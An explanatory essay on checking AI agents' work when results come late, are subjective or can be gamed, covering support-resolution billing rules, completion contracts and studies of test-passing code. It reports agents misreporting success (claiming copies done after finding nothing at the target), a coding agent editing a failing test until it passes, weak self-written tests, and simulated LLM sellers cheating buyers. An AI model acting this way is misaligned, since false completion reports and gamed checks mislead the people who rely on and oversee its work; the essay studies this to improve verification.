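# How to validate AI work when results come late, are matters of judgment or can be gamed

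## Why some AI work is hard to check

Validating AI work means finding out whether it produced the result someone wanted. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund and writing to the customer. The company that sells an agent's work (the provider) and the company that pays for it (the buyer) both need to tell good work from bad. Quick checks exist for much of this work, but they are sometimes wrong.

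In two invented cases, an AI agent's mistake comes to light only after the work seems finished. In the first, a shopper asks an online store why her refund has not arrived. The store's agent finds the order, replies that the money will reach her card within five days, and marks the ticket solved. Six days later she writes again, because the store sent the money to a card she had cancelled. In the second, the store asks a coding agent to apply a new pricing rule, ten percent off orders above $100, wherever prices appear. The agent copies the rule into four files: the basket, the invoice, the confirmation email and the refund calculator. Every test passes and the team accepts the change. A year later the store raises the threshold to $150. A developer updates every copy except the one in the refund calculator, and refunds go out at the wrong amount until an accountant notices.

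The outcome is the result the buyer wants, such as solving the shopper's problem or producing working code that developers can easily change. A proxy is an observable signal that people use in place of the outcome, such as a closed ticket or a passed test. Buyers use proxies because they are available immediately and easy to count. But providers don't agree on what counts as a solved ticket, and maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, reject some code that passes its tests.

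Delay, subjectivity and manipulability can each make a proxy differ from the outcome it stands for. Delay is a problem when a decision is due before the outcome is known. If a shopper returns on day six, a buyer who pays for the AI's work on day thirty can take that into account, but one who pays on day one can't. Subjectivity means that competent judges disagree about the same work. Some experienced developers would reject code that repeats the same function four times, while others would prefer four plain copies to one clever shared function that everybody is afraid to change. Manipulability means that someone can improve the proxy without improving the outcome. For example, a provider can make tickets harder to reopen, and a coding agent can edit a failing test until it passes.

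The refund ticket has all three difficulties. Nobody knows on the first day whether the money will arrive. Support workers could reasonably disagree about whether the agent should have asked which card she still used. And a provider that earns a fee per closed ticket gains from closing this one early. The difficulties also make each other worse. A bad outcome would normally reveal that the provider had gamed the measure, but here it shows up only after the invoice. Even then, the provider can dispute the verdict because the quality of the work is partly a matter of judgment.

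### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can pass work whose outcome is bad (false acceptance) or reject work whose outcome is good (false rejection).

A false acceptance does most of its harm to the buyer, which has paid for an answer that didn't hold and pays again for a support worker when the customer returns with the same problem. The customer loses time and perhaps patience. With code, a developer who joined the team long after the change may have to deal with the fault. A false rejection hurts the provider when payment depends on acceptance, because it did the work and earns nothing. The buyer loses too, because it pays a person to redo work that was already acceptable.

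Suppose an agent has really solved 900 of 1,000 tickets. A check that passes 95% of the solved tickets and 40% of the unsolved ones makes 45 false rejections and 40 false acceptances. If a false acceptance costs $30 and a false rejection costs $6, these errors cost $1,470. A stricter check that passes 85% of the solved tickets and 20% of the unsolved ones makes errors that cost $1,410. The total barely changes, but the cost of false acceptances falls from $1,200 to $600, while the cost of false rejections rises from $270 to $810. A buyer and a provider could therefore prefer different checks. Neither can calculate these figures on the day of delivery, because nobody knows yet how many tickets were really solved.

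### Hidden effort, and goods that buyers cannot judge

One form of moral hazard arises when a buyer can't see how much effort the seller makes. Economists had studied this problem for decades before anyone sold the work of AI agents. A store that uses an AI agent for customer support, for example, can see that a ticket was closed but not whether the agent confirmed the card number. If the provider earns the same fee either way, it has little reason to pay for the more careful work.

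An AI agent whose designers gave it an imperfect objective can reach a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, even if it has no hidden agenda. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own. The result for the buyer is much the same as if they did.

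The harm from hidden effort depends on what the buyer eventually learns. A shopper can judge a coat before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third class, credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner of a car that now runs cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer still worries after the car is repaired and the bill is paid.

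AI work falls on both sides of this line, sometimes within one job. For the shopper, the refund answer is like the meal, because in six days she knows whether it was right. For the store, it can be a credence good, because the ticket of a shopper who gives up and buys elsewhere looks the same as a successful one. The pricing rule is a credence good for any buyer who does not read code. When refunds go wrong a year later, the store may never trace the fault to the agent's change.

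In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a small market of this kind with GPT-5.1, a large language model (LLM), in every role. Four sellers compete for four buyers, and each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems; an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. Only the seller knows which problem the buyer has. Sellers can therefore under-treat (apply the cheap treatment to a big problem), over-treat (apply the expensive one to a small problem) or overcharge (bill for the expensive one after giving the cheap one).

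Standard theory predicts that selfish sellers will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Competition then drives that price down to 3, big problems go unsolved, and the eight participants earn 12 between them. A liability rule, under which sellers must solve the problem, doubles that to 24. In the simulations, single-round markets without liability mostly broke down, except where the researchers had instructed the sellers to care about total welfare. Over sixteen rounds, low prices drew most buyers in, and sellers without instructions to care about others kept cheating them. The researchers built opportunities for fraud into the game, so the result doesn't show how often commercial agents cheat. But it suggests that repeat business alone may not keep a seller honest when buyers watch the price and cannot see the work.

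### Is checking becoming the expensive part?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the worry to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Their working paper, dated February 2026, gives every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it depends on people:

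$$c_H = \frac{w \cdot t}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the expert's wage, $S$ is the expert's stock of experience, and $t$ is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about the result is known. Latency matters even if the inspection takes minutes, because whoever signs off stays responsible for as long as an error can go undetected.

To illustrate the effect of delay, suppose a reviewer's daily wage $w$ is 10 and their experience $S$ is 5. Verifying the refund, which takes 6 days to prove right or wrong, costs 12. Verifying the pricing rule costs 360 if its fault takes 180 days to surface. A buyer who will spend at most 50 on verification can afford to check the refund but not the pricing rule. Doubling the reviewer's experience would cut the cost of checking the pricing rule to 180 if wages stayed the same, but in practice the saving is smaller because experienced people charge more. In one version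 of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so hiring a more experienced reviewer makes verification more expensive.

A task is cheap to automate when the agent costs less than a person's wage, and affordable to verify when $c_H$ stays below the verification budget. Those two tests sort all work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
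| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but nothing comparable moves them from right to left, because human time and experience grow slowly. Experience may even shrink, since junior staff used to gain it from routine work that agents now do. The Runaway Risk Zone therefore grows, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy agents there anyway. A company that bears only a small fraction of the harm from its errors has little reason to pay to prevent them. Buyers who cannot tell careful work from careless work will not pay extra for care, so careless sellers undercut careful ones.

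The paper presents a model and contains no data of its own on what verification costs or how fast that cost is changing. Its central result follows from how the formulas are set up, because computing power divides the cost to automate but does not appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify. The result also depends partly on the definition of "verification", which covers only what no metric yet captures. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a test suite can perform it, the model counts it as execution. The model does explain well why a late result is expensive to vouch for, even when looking at it takes no time.

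AI can make checking cheaper too, but Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. If both are wrong about a company's refund policy in the same way, the checker approves the mistake and the buyer becomes falsely confident in the work. In their model, the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows, but shared errors carry a penalty. They assume this penalty is large and do not estimate it.

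Recent experiments give some support to the reply on price. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results from *Terminal-Bench*, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, in which AI critics reviewed the agents' work and the agents revised it. Four critics cost about $0.14 a trial, compared with $0.48 for the agent's own work and revisions. Using four critics instead of one raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.8%. A second round of review raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

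In some studies, checking AI work cost more than producing it. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, checking every step multiplied the total bill by 2.1 to 3.9, depending on which model did the checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had AI agents fact-check misinformation written by other models. An article from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to generate and 17.9 cents to check, about 13 times as much, and web searches accounted for most of the difference.

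A high ratio of verification cost to generation cost doesn't necessarily make verification unaffordable. Under the model, verification is affordable when it costs less than the buyer will spend on it, and 18 cents meets that test for nearly anything worth buying. A low ratio can also mislead. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax" for software, the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code, and warns that a team can lower it by skipping tests or approving code without proper review. The ratio also depends on the period over which costs are counted. The pricing rule looks easy to check on the day the team accepts it, but every developer who later works on prices must determine again whether the four copies agree. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*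 (2026) describes the same pattern in research, where an author structures an argument once and each later reader has to reconstruct it.

The reply holds for checks that a machine can run on the day of delivery, and it will probably get stronger there. It is much weaker when results come late. An AI critic that reads the refund conversation on the first day might notice that nobody confirmed the card, but it cannot observe whether the shopper comes back on the sixth.

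### Four routes to verification

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify that an agent has completed a task. The buyer can inspect the result directly. It can hire a trusted third party, such as an auditor or a panel of experts. It can demand a cryptographic proof, which shows mathematically that a given program ran correctly on a given input. Or it can have several agents judge the work independently and reward those that give the majority answer.

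The proposed check for code generation is direct inspection, provided that test cases exist for what the code should do. The pricing rule has such test cases and passes inspection. The other methods are not obviously better. A cryptographic proof would show that the discount program ran as written, which was never in doubt. Several agents voting might all approve the copies, especially if they share a model. Expert auditors might disagree about whether to object.

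The framework also advises splitting any hard-to-verify task into smaller pieces until each has its own check. That would make things worse here, because each of the four files is correct on its own and the problem is that there are four of them.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that judges can disagree about subjective tasks even with a precise rubric, and that errors may surface long after a task counts as complete. They propose that the agent's side pay a deposit before the work starts, which gives it a reason to take care. The buyer then has a set period to dispute the work, a panel rules on disputes, and the agent's reputation can be marked down later. But the task counts as a success unless the buyer disputes it within that period, and a buyer can dispute only the failures it notices. A buyer who has to decide today based on a closed ticket or a passed test needs to know how often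 that signal accompanies a bad outcome, and what it would take to find out.

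## Writing down what counts as done

A buyer can't find out how often closed tickets had bad outcomes until someone writes down what a good outcome is. In customer support, the provider usually does this. Craig Durr, an industry analyst interviewed for TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, points out that providers share no standard for a "solved" conversation, so their advertised prices are not comparable. The provider also picks the signal that counts as success and bills the buyer based on it.

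A usable definition settles six points, which the shopper's refund can illustrate:

- The event counted. A shopper who writes twice about one refund has had two conversations but only one problem.
- The evidence. This could be her thanks, a language model's reading of the conversation, or the store's payment records.
- Who records the verdict: the agent, its provider, the store or an outsider.
- The follow-up window, meaning the fixed time after delivery during which later failures count. The right length depends on how late customers tend to come back.
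- What silence means, since many customers never reply.
- What reverses the verdict. She may return on day six, in the old conversation or in a new one.

Silence from customers causes the most trouble, and not only when shoppers give up and buy elsewhere. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of a loyal customer who decides that returning an item isn't worth the effort and stops replying, so the store pays for a resolution.

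*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying how company agents should behave, adds a third verdict, "indeterminate", to pass and fail so that missing evidence isn't treated as a finding. A failed lookup, for example, doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. The method leaves indeterminate cases out of the success rate and reports them separately for rules about quality, but counts them as failures for rules about safety. Song has not tested the method in a controlled experiment, but this part of it rests mostly on logic. If a store records the outcome as unknown when it hears nothing from a customer, it can see how much its success rate depends on those cases.

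### What support providers charge for

Fin, an AI support agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per outcome on top of a base plan (terms as of September 2026). Most outcomes are resolutions. A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer. It is assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of customer inactivity after an answer is enough. According to Fin's FAQ, the buyer pays even when a frustrated customer simply leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. There is no charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied.

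The buyer also pays for some handoffs. If the agent completes a procedure that the buyer set up to end by passing the customer to a support worker, that counts as an outcome too.

When a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin's provider deducts the charge, even if the return falls in a later billing period. But the terms have no provision for a customer who starts a new conversation about the same problem.

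One customer's count suggests how much a "resolved" label can overstate what an agent solved. In the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. The dashboard marked 16 of the 40 tickets involving the agent as resolved, but bosbeest judged that the agent had not solved 9 of those 16. By that count, the agent solved 7 of 40, or 17.5%, rather than the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The sample is tiny and comes from an annoyed customer, so it is weak evidence of typical error rates.

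Intercom told its business customers at an event that they would not be charged for the agent's answer if a support worker replied after it. The company later withdrew that statement in a forum thread, saying that only a request for help from the end customer prevents a charge. So if a worker notices a wrong answer and corrects it without being asked, the correction doesn't change the bill.

Zendesk (2026), which sells helpdesk software, changed its definitions on May 18. Once a customer has gone 72 hours without following up, a language model (an LLM judge) now reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfied the request. If it did, the conversation counts as a "verified" resolution. If not, it counts as a "contained" one, meaning that no person had to step in. Buyers pay only for verified resolutions, at $1.50 each with a volume commitment or $2.00 without one, according to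 TechTarget. Zendesk's description of the two tiers has no rule for a customer who returns after the verdict.

The judge can catch an empty answer. Zendesk's marketing criticizes rival platforms for counting it as a success when a customer asks about a refund and is told only that refunds take 5–7 business days. The answer given to the invented shopper would be harder to catch, because it was specific and plausible, and nothing in the conversation mentioned the cancelled card.

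Definitions also change, so a buyer should keep dated copies. Under the rules Zendesk had in March 2026, some messaging conversations came up for evaluation by default two hours after the first message. In November the company announced a plan under which buyers set an "Outcome Budget" and Zendesk evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 14, 2026. For a conversation to count as resolved under the rules in HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the agent must share a source, such as a help article, or perform an action, such as a password reset. The visitor must then go 72 hours from their last message without asking for a person or triggering a handoff rule. After that, the resolution is final, even if the customer later complains or asks for a person. If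 the customer replies to an email thread after the 72 hours, the conversation reopens, and HubSpot charges again if it is resolved a second time. HubSpot describes this as payment for separate issues, but its page gives no test for whether the issues are separate.

The remaining details vary widely among three other providers. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, according to CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users* reports that Salesforce also has a deal to buy Fin. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, obtained the formal definition of a resolution. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and either the customer never went to a person or the final feedback was explicitly positive.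 Read literally, this definition includes a conversation that a person rescued and the customer then praised. But Salesforce promised in its announcement not to charge when a customer asks for a person, so a buyer should settle that point in writing.

Gorgias, a helpdesk for online stores, counts a conversation as automated if the customer needs no help from a person within 72 hours (terms as of February 2026). A reply to a closed ticket opens a new ticket after ten days by email but after three by chat. A shopper who returns on day six would therefore be in her old ticket if she emailed and in a new one if she used chat. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff and approval from the company's LLM judge. It doesn't mention a follow-up window or a way to reverse a resolution. Atlassian doesn't charge for resolutions yet but plans to.

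### Five conversations under three sets of rules

Suppose five customers ask about refunds. In each case the agent looks up the order, takes an action and gives a clear answer, and nobody asks for a person at that point. The first two customers get their money, but the other three don't. Two of those three come back on day six, and a support worker fixes the problem.

| What the customer does | Solved by the agent? | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot |
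|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the agent | Yes | Charges | Charges if the judge approves | Charges |
| Stays silent, has the money | Yes | Charges | Charges if the judge approves | Charges |
| Stays silent, has given up | No | Charges | Charges if the judge approves | Charges |
| Returns to the same conversation | No | Deducts the charge | No stated rule for reversing a charge | Keeps the charge |
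| Opens a new conversation | No | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule for linking the two |

The second and third conversations can be identical word for word, so any rule that relies only on the transcript and the clock has to treat them alike, however good the judge is. Even the first row is less reliable than it looks, because a customer who says thanks on day one has only received a promise.

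When a provider's terms don't cover the case in the last row, the first charge probably stands. On that assumption, Fin collects four fees, or $3.96, and HubSpot collects five, or $2.50. Zendesk could collect up to $7.50 at its committed price if the judge approves every conversation, and less for each one it rejects. The agent solved two problems, so the price per solved problem is $1.98 for Fin, $1.25 for HubSpot and at most $3.75 for Zendesk. These five cases are not a realistic mix and can't be used to rank the providers, but a buyer can do the same calculation with its own tickets.

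If the customer came back earlier, some of the answers would change. On day two the 72-hour windows are still open, so a request for more help would stop Zendesk from counting the conversation as verified. To have the same effect at HubSpot, the customer would have to ask for a person or trigger a handoff rule. Any other follow-up message would only restart the 72-hour window.

Durr suggests a similar exercise before signing, using four real cases: one the agent handles fully, one it hands off immediately, one it hands off after a diagnosis, and one it completes with a person's approval. A buyer needs both these cases, which test who gets credit for shared work, and the five above, which test what happens after the agent has finished.

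### How a new formula raises the success rate

The "automated resolution rate" on a Zendesk dashboard is the share of conversations that the agent resolved. Until May 2026 the numerator included only verified resolutions. It now also includes contained ones, while the denominator is still all conversations.

In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, 200 contained only small talk or system messages between customers and the agent ("unassisted"). In another 300, the agent helped before a support worker took over ("assisted escalations"). The remaining 500 ended without a support worker taking over, and the judge approved 350 and rejected 150.

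$$\text{old rate} = \frac{350}{200+300+150+350} = 35\% \qquad \text{new rate} = \frac{150+350}{200+300+150+350} = 50\%$$

The agent does the same work in both cases, and the bill is the same because Zendesk still charges only for the 350. The company told customers that the rate might rise and why. It is also recalculating up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard should show no sudden jump. But numbers that people copied from the dashboard earlier can mislead them. A manager who compares this month's 50% with the 35% in last year's report will see an improvement that never happened, and a team with a target of 40% will have met it without doing anything.

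The denominator matters just as much. If the 200 unassisted conversations didn't count, the same work would give a rate of 62.5%.

A buyer looking for customers who gave up can start with the 150 contained conversations, in which the customer went quiet and a judge did not confirm a resolution. The split also helps explain why list prices mislead. Zendesk's advertised price per resolution is about 50% higher than Fin's, but its bill for these 500 conversations would probably be only 6% higher. Under Fin's rules, all 500 would probably count as resolutions and cost $495 before the base plan. Zendesk would charge $525 for its 350 verified resolutions at the committed price.

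### Tasks that leave a checkable state

Support conversations are hard to check because the evidence is mostly talk. Other tasks change something that a program can inspect afterwards, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. For these, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) proposes a "completion contract", under which the agent doing the work has no say in whether it is complete.

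An operator writes the contract before the agent starts. It names a condition that a program can test, a start time and a deadline, the party responsible for meeting the condition, and what to do if that party fails. For the task "copy this file to site B", the condition could be that site B holds the expected number of bytes. A separate program checks the condition every few seconds until the deadline. It runs outside the agent's session with read-only access, and the agent never sees its results, so nothing the agent writes about its own work can count as evidence.

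The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Fulfilled" means it confirmed that the condition was met by the deadline. "Violated" means it had readable evidence and the condition was not met in time. "NotDetermined" means it couldn't get enough evidence to decide. Late work remains a violation even if a retry later succeeds, so the record separates first-time successes from successes that needed a retry.

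Orzechowski and colleagues tested this on a live data service that joins storage sites run by different organizations. Changes take time to spread between the sites, so a command can succeed before its result is visible. Seven models each tried to copy files to a site in eight runs and to delete files everywhere in another eight, with a deadline of 30 seconds. The researchers compared four common checks with the outside verifier's verdicts. The copying task had 23 violations and 33 fulfilled runs, and the deletion task had 16 violations and 40 fulfilled runs.

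| Check | Copying: false acceptances (of 23) | Copying: false rejections (of 33) | Deletion: false acceptances (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Successful calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An LLM judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In 20 of the 21 false reports of success on copying tasks, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it mistook the successful submission of a transfer job for the arrival of the file. In other runs it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file's size, or the file arrived after the deadline.

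The LLM judge made the opposite error. It accepted no bad work, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 good copies and all 40 good deletions, often because it could not reach a verdict. This shows what can happen when a judge has only the transcript and the task's result isn't in it. The finding doesn't carry over directly to Zendesk's judge, which grades different material under different instructions.

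The outside verifier is bound to score perfectly in this comparison because the others are judged against its verdict. Better evidence comes from a second set of runs, in which the system let an agent report completion only after a "Fulfilled" verdict and otherwise waited or made the agent try again. Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended in an accepted completion, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three were openly reported as unverified. Half of the 112 runs included a deliberate delay that made the deadline impossible to meet on the first attempt. Of the 56 runs without the delay, 29 still needed a second attempt or a further check. For the two models whose bills the researchers could measure directly, requiring the verdict added 5–17% to the cost of running the model.

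In a separate comparison, telling the agent the condition and the deadline cut violations in copying from 23 of 56 runs to 8. But the agents still reported six of those eight as complete. Clear instructions improved the work much more than they improved the reports, so a buyer who gives good instructions still needs an independent check.

A completion contract catches only the failures its condition tests for. If the condition only counts bytes, a corrupted file of the right size would pass. The study covered agents that make mistakes, but not agents that try to deceive the verifier. Its contracts started from two templates that an operator had written. A language model rebuilt the right contract from all 112 of the study's goals, but those goals followed the same templates. Orzechowski and colleagues treat turning free-form goals into conditions as a separate problem. That may be the larger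 problem for a buyer, because requests like "sort out this customer's refund" and "add the discount rule cleanly" are free-form goals.

### A definition for a ticket and one for a code change

Parts of those goals can become conditions. For the refund, the store could write:

A refund problem counts as solved if the store's payment records show that the right amount went out and did not come back, and the customer does not ask for more help with that refund within 14 days of the agent's answer. A request for more help counts whether the customer reopens the old ticket or starts a new one. The store checks the payment records itself and matches customers by order number across all channels to find repeat requests. If the records are missing, the store reports the result separately as unknown.

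The 14 days are a placeholder, but they cover the shopper who returns on day six. Matching by order number closes the gap in the last row of the table, because her second conversation now counts against the first.

For the pricing rule, the definition could cover a pull request, which is what developers call a proposed code change:

> The change counts as done if a maintainer has merged the pull request, and tests that the agent cannot edit show the right price in the basket, the invoice, the confirmation email and the refund calculator. In a trial run, changing the $100 threshold in one place must change all four results. The buyer's own system runs these checks on the merged code and records the results. If a check cannot run, the result is unknown. The change no longer counts as done if a developer undoes it, or traces a fault to it, within 90 days. If nobody reports a fault in that time,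 the record reads "no fault found".

The agent's four copies of the rule would fail the trial run on the day of delivery, a year before the accountant found the wrong refunds. But the trial run catches the problem only because its author expected the threshold to change. If the store later wanted a different discount for each country, code that passed all of these checks could still be hard to change.

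## Checking code beyond its tests

A test checks what code does by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. But two pieces of code that do the same thing can differ a lot in how easily a developer can change them. Two short Python versions of the invented store's pricing rule show this. Version A follows the agent, which copied the rule into four places, and version B keeps it in one.

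```python
# Version A: four copies of the rule
def basket(amount):
    return amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount

def invoice(amount):
    return amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount

def email(amount):
    return amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount

def refund(amount):
    return amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount
```

```python
# Version B: one rule, used in four places
def price(amount):
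    return amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount

def basket(amount):
    return price(amount)

def invoice(amount):
    return price(amount)

def email(amount):
    return price(amount)

def refund(amount):
    return price(amount)
```

Both versions pass these tests:

```python
for total in (basket, invoice, email, refund):
    assert total(100) == 100
    assert total(200) == 180
```

The difference appears when the store asks for something new. This table counts the functions a developer would have to edit:

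| Next change | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to $150 | 4 | 1 |
| Raise the discount to 15% | 4 | 1 |
| Set a different discount for each country | 4 | 5 |

Version B takes more edits in the last row because every function now needs the customer's country, so the developer has to change the shared function and all four that call it. Which version is easier to change depends on what the store wants next, and a reviewer can only guess at that.

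These tests would also have missed the forgotten copy in the refund calculator, because a $100 order gets no discount and a $200 order gets one under either threshold. But a customer who paid $120 gets only $108 back.

### What maintainers do with code that passes

In a study from March 2026, researchers measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written code that had passed its tests. They recruited four maintainers from open-source Python projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which builds documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. The code was written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported to open-source projects. A problem counts as solved if the model's patch (its code change) passes tests that the model never sees.

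The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one. They accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

Reviewers sometimes turn down good work too, so the researchers added 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones were near misses, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. The researchers treated 68% as full marks and rescaled the models' results to match:

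$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that just under 60% of the patches passed the tests and just under a quarter satisfied a maintainer, or about a third after the adjustment. The researchers conclude that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

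The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, and the study's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The 68% baseline has a standard 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. With a baseline of 54%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and with 80% it would grow to about 29. The gap's size is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. The maintainers were also objecting to more than missing finishing touches. When the researchers counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way to ready as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

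The maintainers rejected passing patches because they didn't fix the reported problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for instance long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the patches that now passed had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 did clearly worse than the Claude models. Poor code is also the problem with version A of the pricing rule. A patch that passes without fixing the problem is a more basic failure, because tests are meant to check what the code does.

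The study's setup put the models at a disadvantage in some ways and favored them in others. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. The reviewers didn't have the automated checks that usually run on a pull request, though the researchers told them that the patches had passed tests. They may also have recognized some of the human patches. But the researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, which a real project might not do. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times larger, when only the best models of their time are included. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, and researchers have since mostly audited tests, rerun merged patches or measured code structure instead of repeating the blinded review with newer models.

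### Tests that reject good code

Tests also fail patches that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

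In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one specific solution. One problem was to make the code checker Pylint show type information in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covers only one of three bugs that the original developer fixed together, but the tests check all three.

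Models sometimes pass such tests anyway because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, so an honest solution could fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning correctly recalled which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decisions, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

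Some SWE-Bench Pro tests were too strict, but others were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, where incomplete work could therefore pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

Unfair tests were rarer in the maintainer study than in these audits. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27. But OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are more common. Suppose 15 of 100 problems have tests that reject every answer. A weak model that solves 50 of the 85 fair problems has 50 failures, and unfair tests cause 15 of them, or 30%. A strong model that solves 80 has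 only 20 failures, and the same 15 make up 75% of them. So as agents improve, a failed test becomes weaker evidence of bad work, even if the tests don't change.

The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether a particular failed patch was good. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. The sample was small, so one wrong rejection in 27 problems is compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%.

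### A merge is a proxy too

Tests err in both directions, so a buyer might prefer to count merged pull requests. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what a merge proves about changes meant to make software faster. They collected 1,262 performance problems that six coding agents had tried to fix in 582 public projects. The projects had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The researchers then ran the code before and after 30 of the merged fixes and measured its performance at three workload sizes.

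Under the main workload, 18 of the 30 fixes delivered what they promised and three brought a smaller gain than they claimed. Of the other nine, six showed no improvement of at least 5% and three made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behavior in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. One of these was a fix to a rate limiter, which holds back clients that send too many requests. After the fix, the limiter let a blocked client through again once more than 1,024 clients were active.

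The tests that came with the fixes could rarely have revealed any of this. For 28 of the fixes, the researchers could run the new tests on the old code. In 17 of those cases the tests passed there too, so they gave no evidence that the fix did anything. In the build tool Rsbuild, an agent added a speed test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job the old code already finished in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would still pass if the code became 2,000 times slower.

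The failure rate of nine in 30 is probably higher than the rate for merged fixes in general, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could run in isolation. This favored small changes whose gains vanish easily in a larger program. Still, a merge clearly didn't guarantee that anyone had measured the speed.

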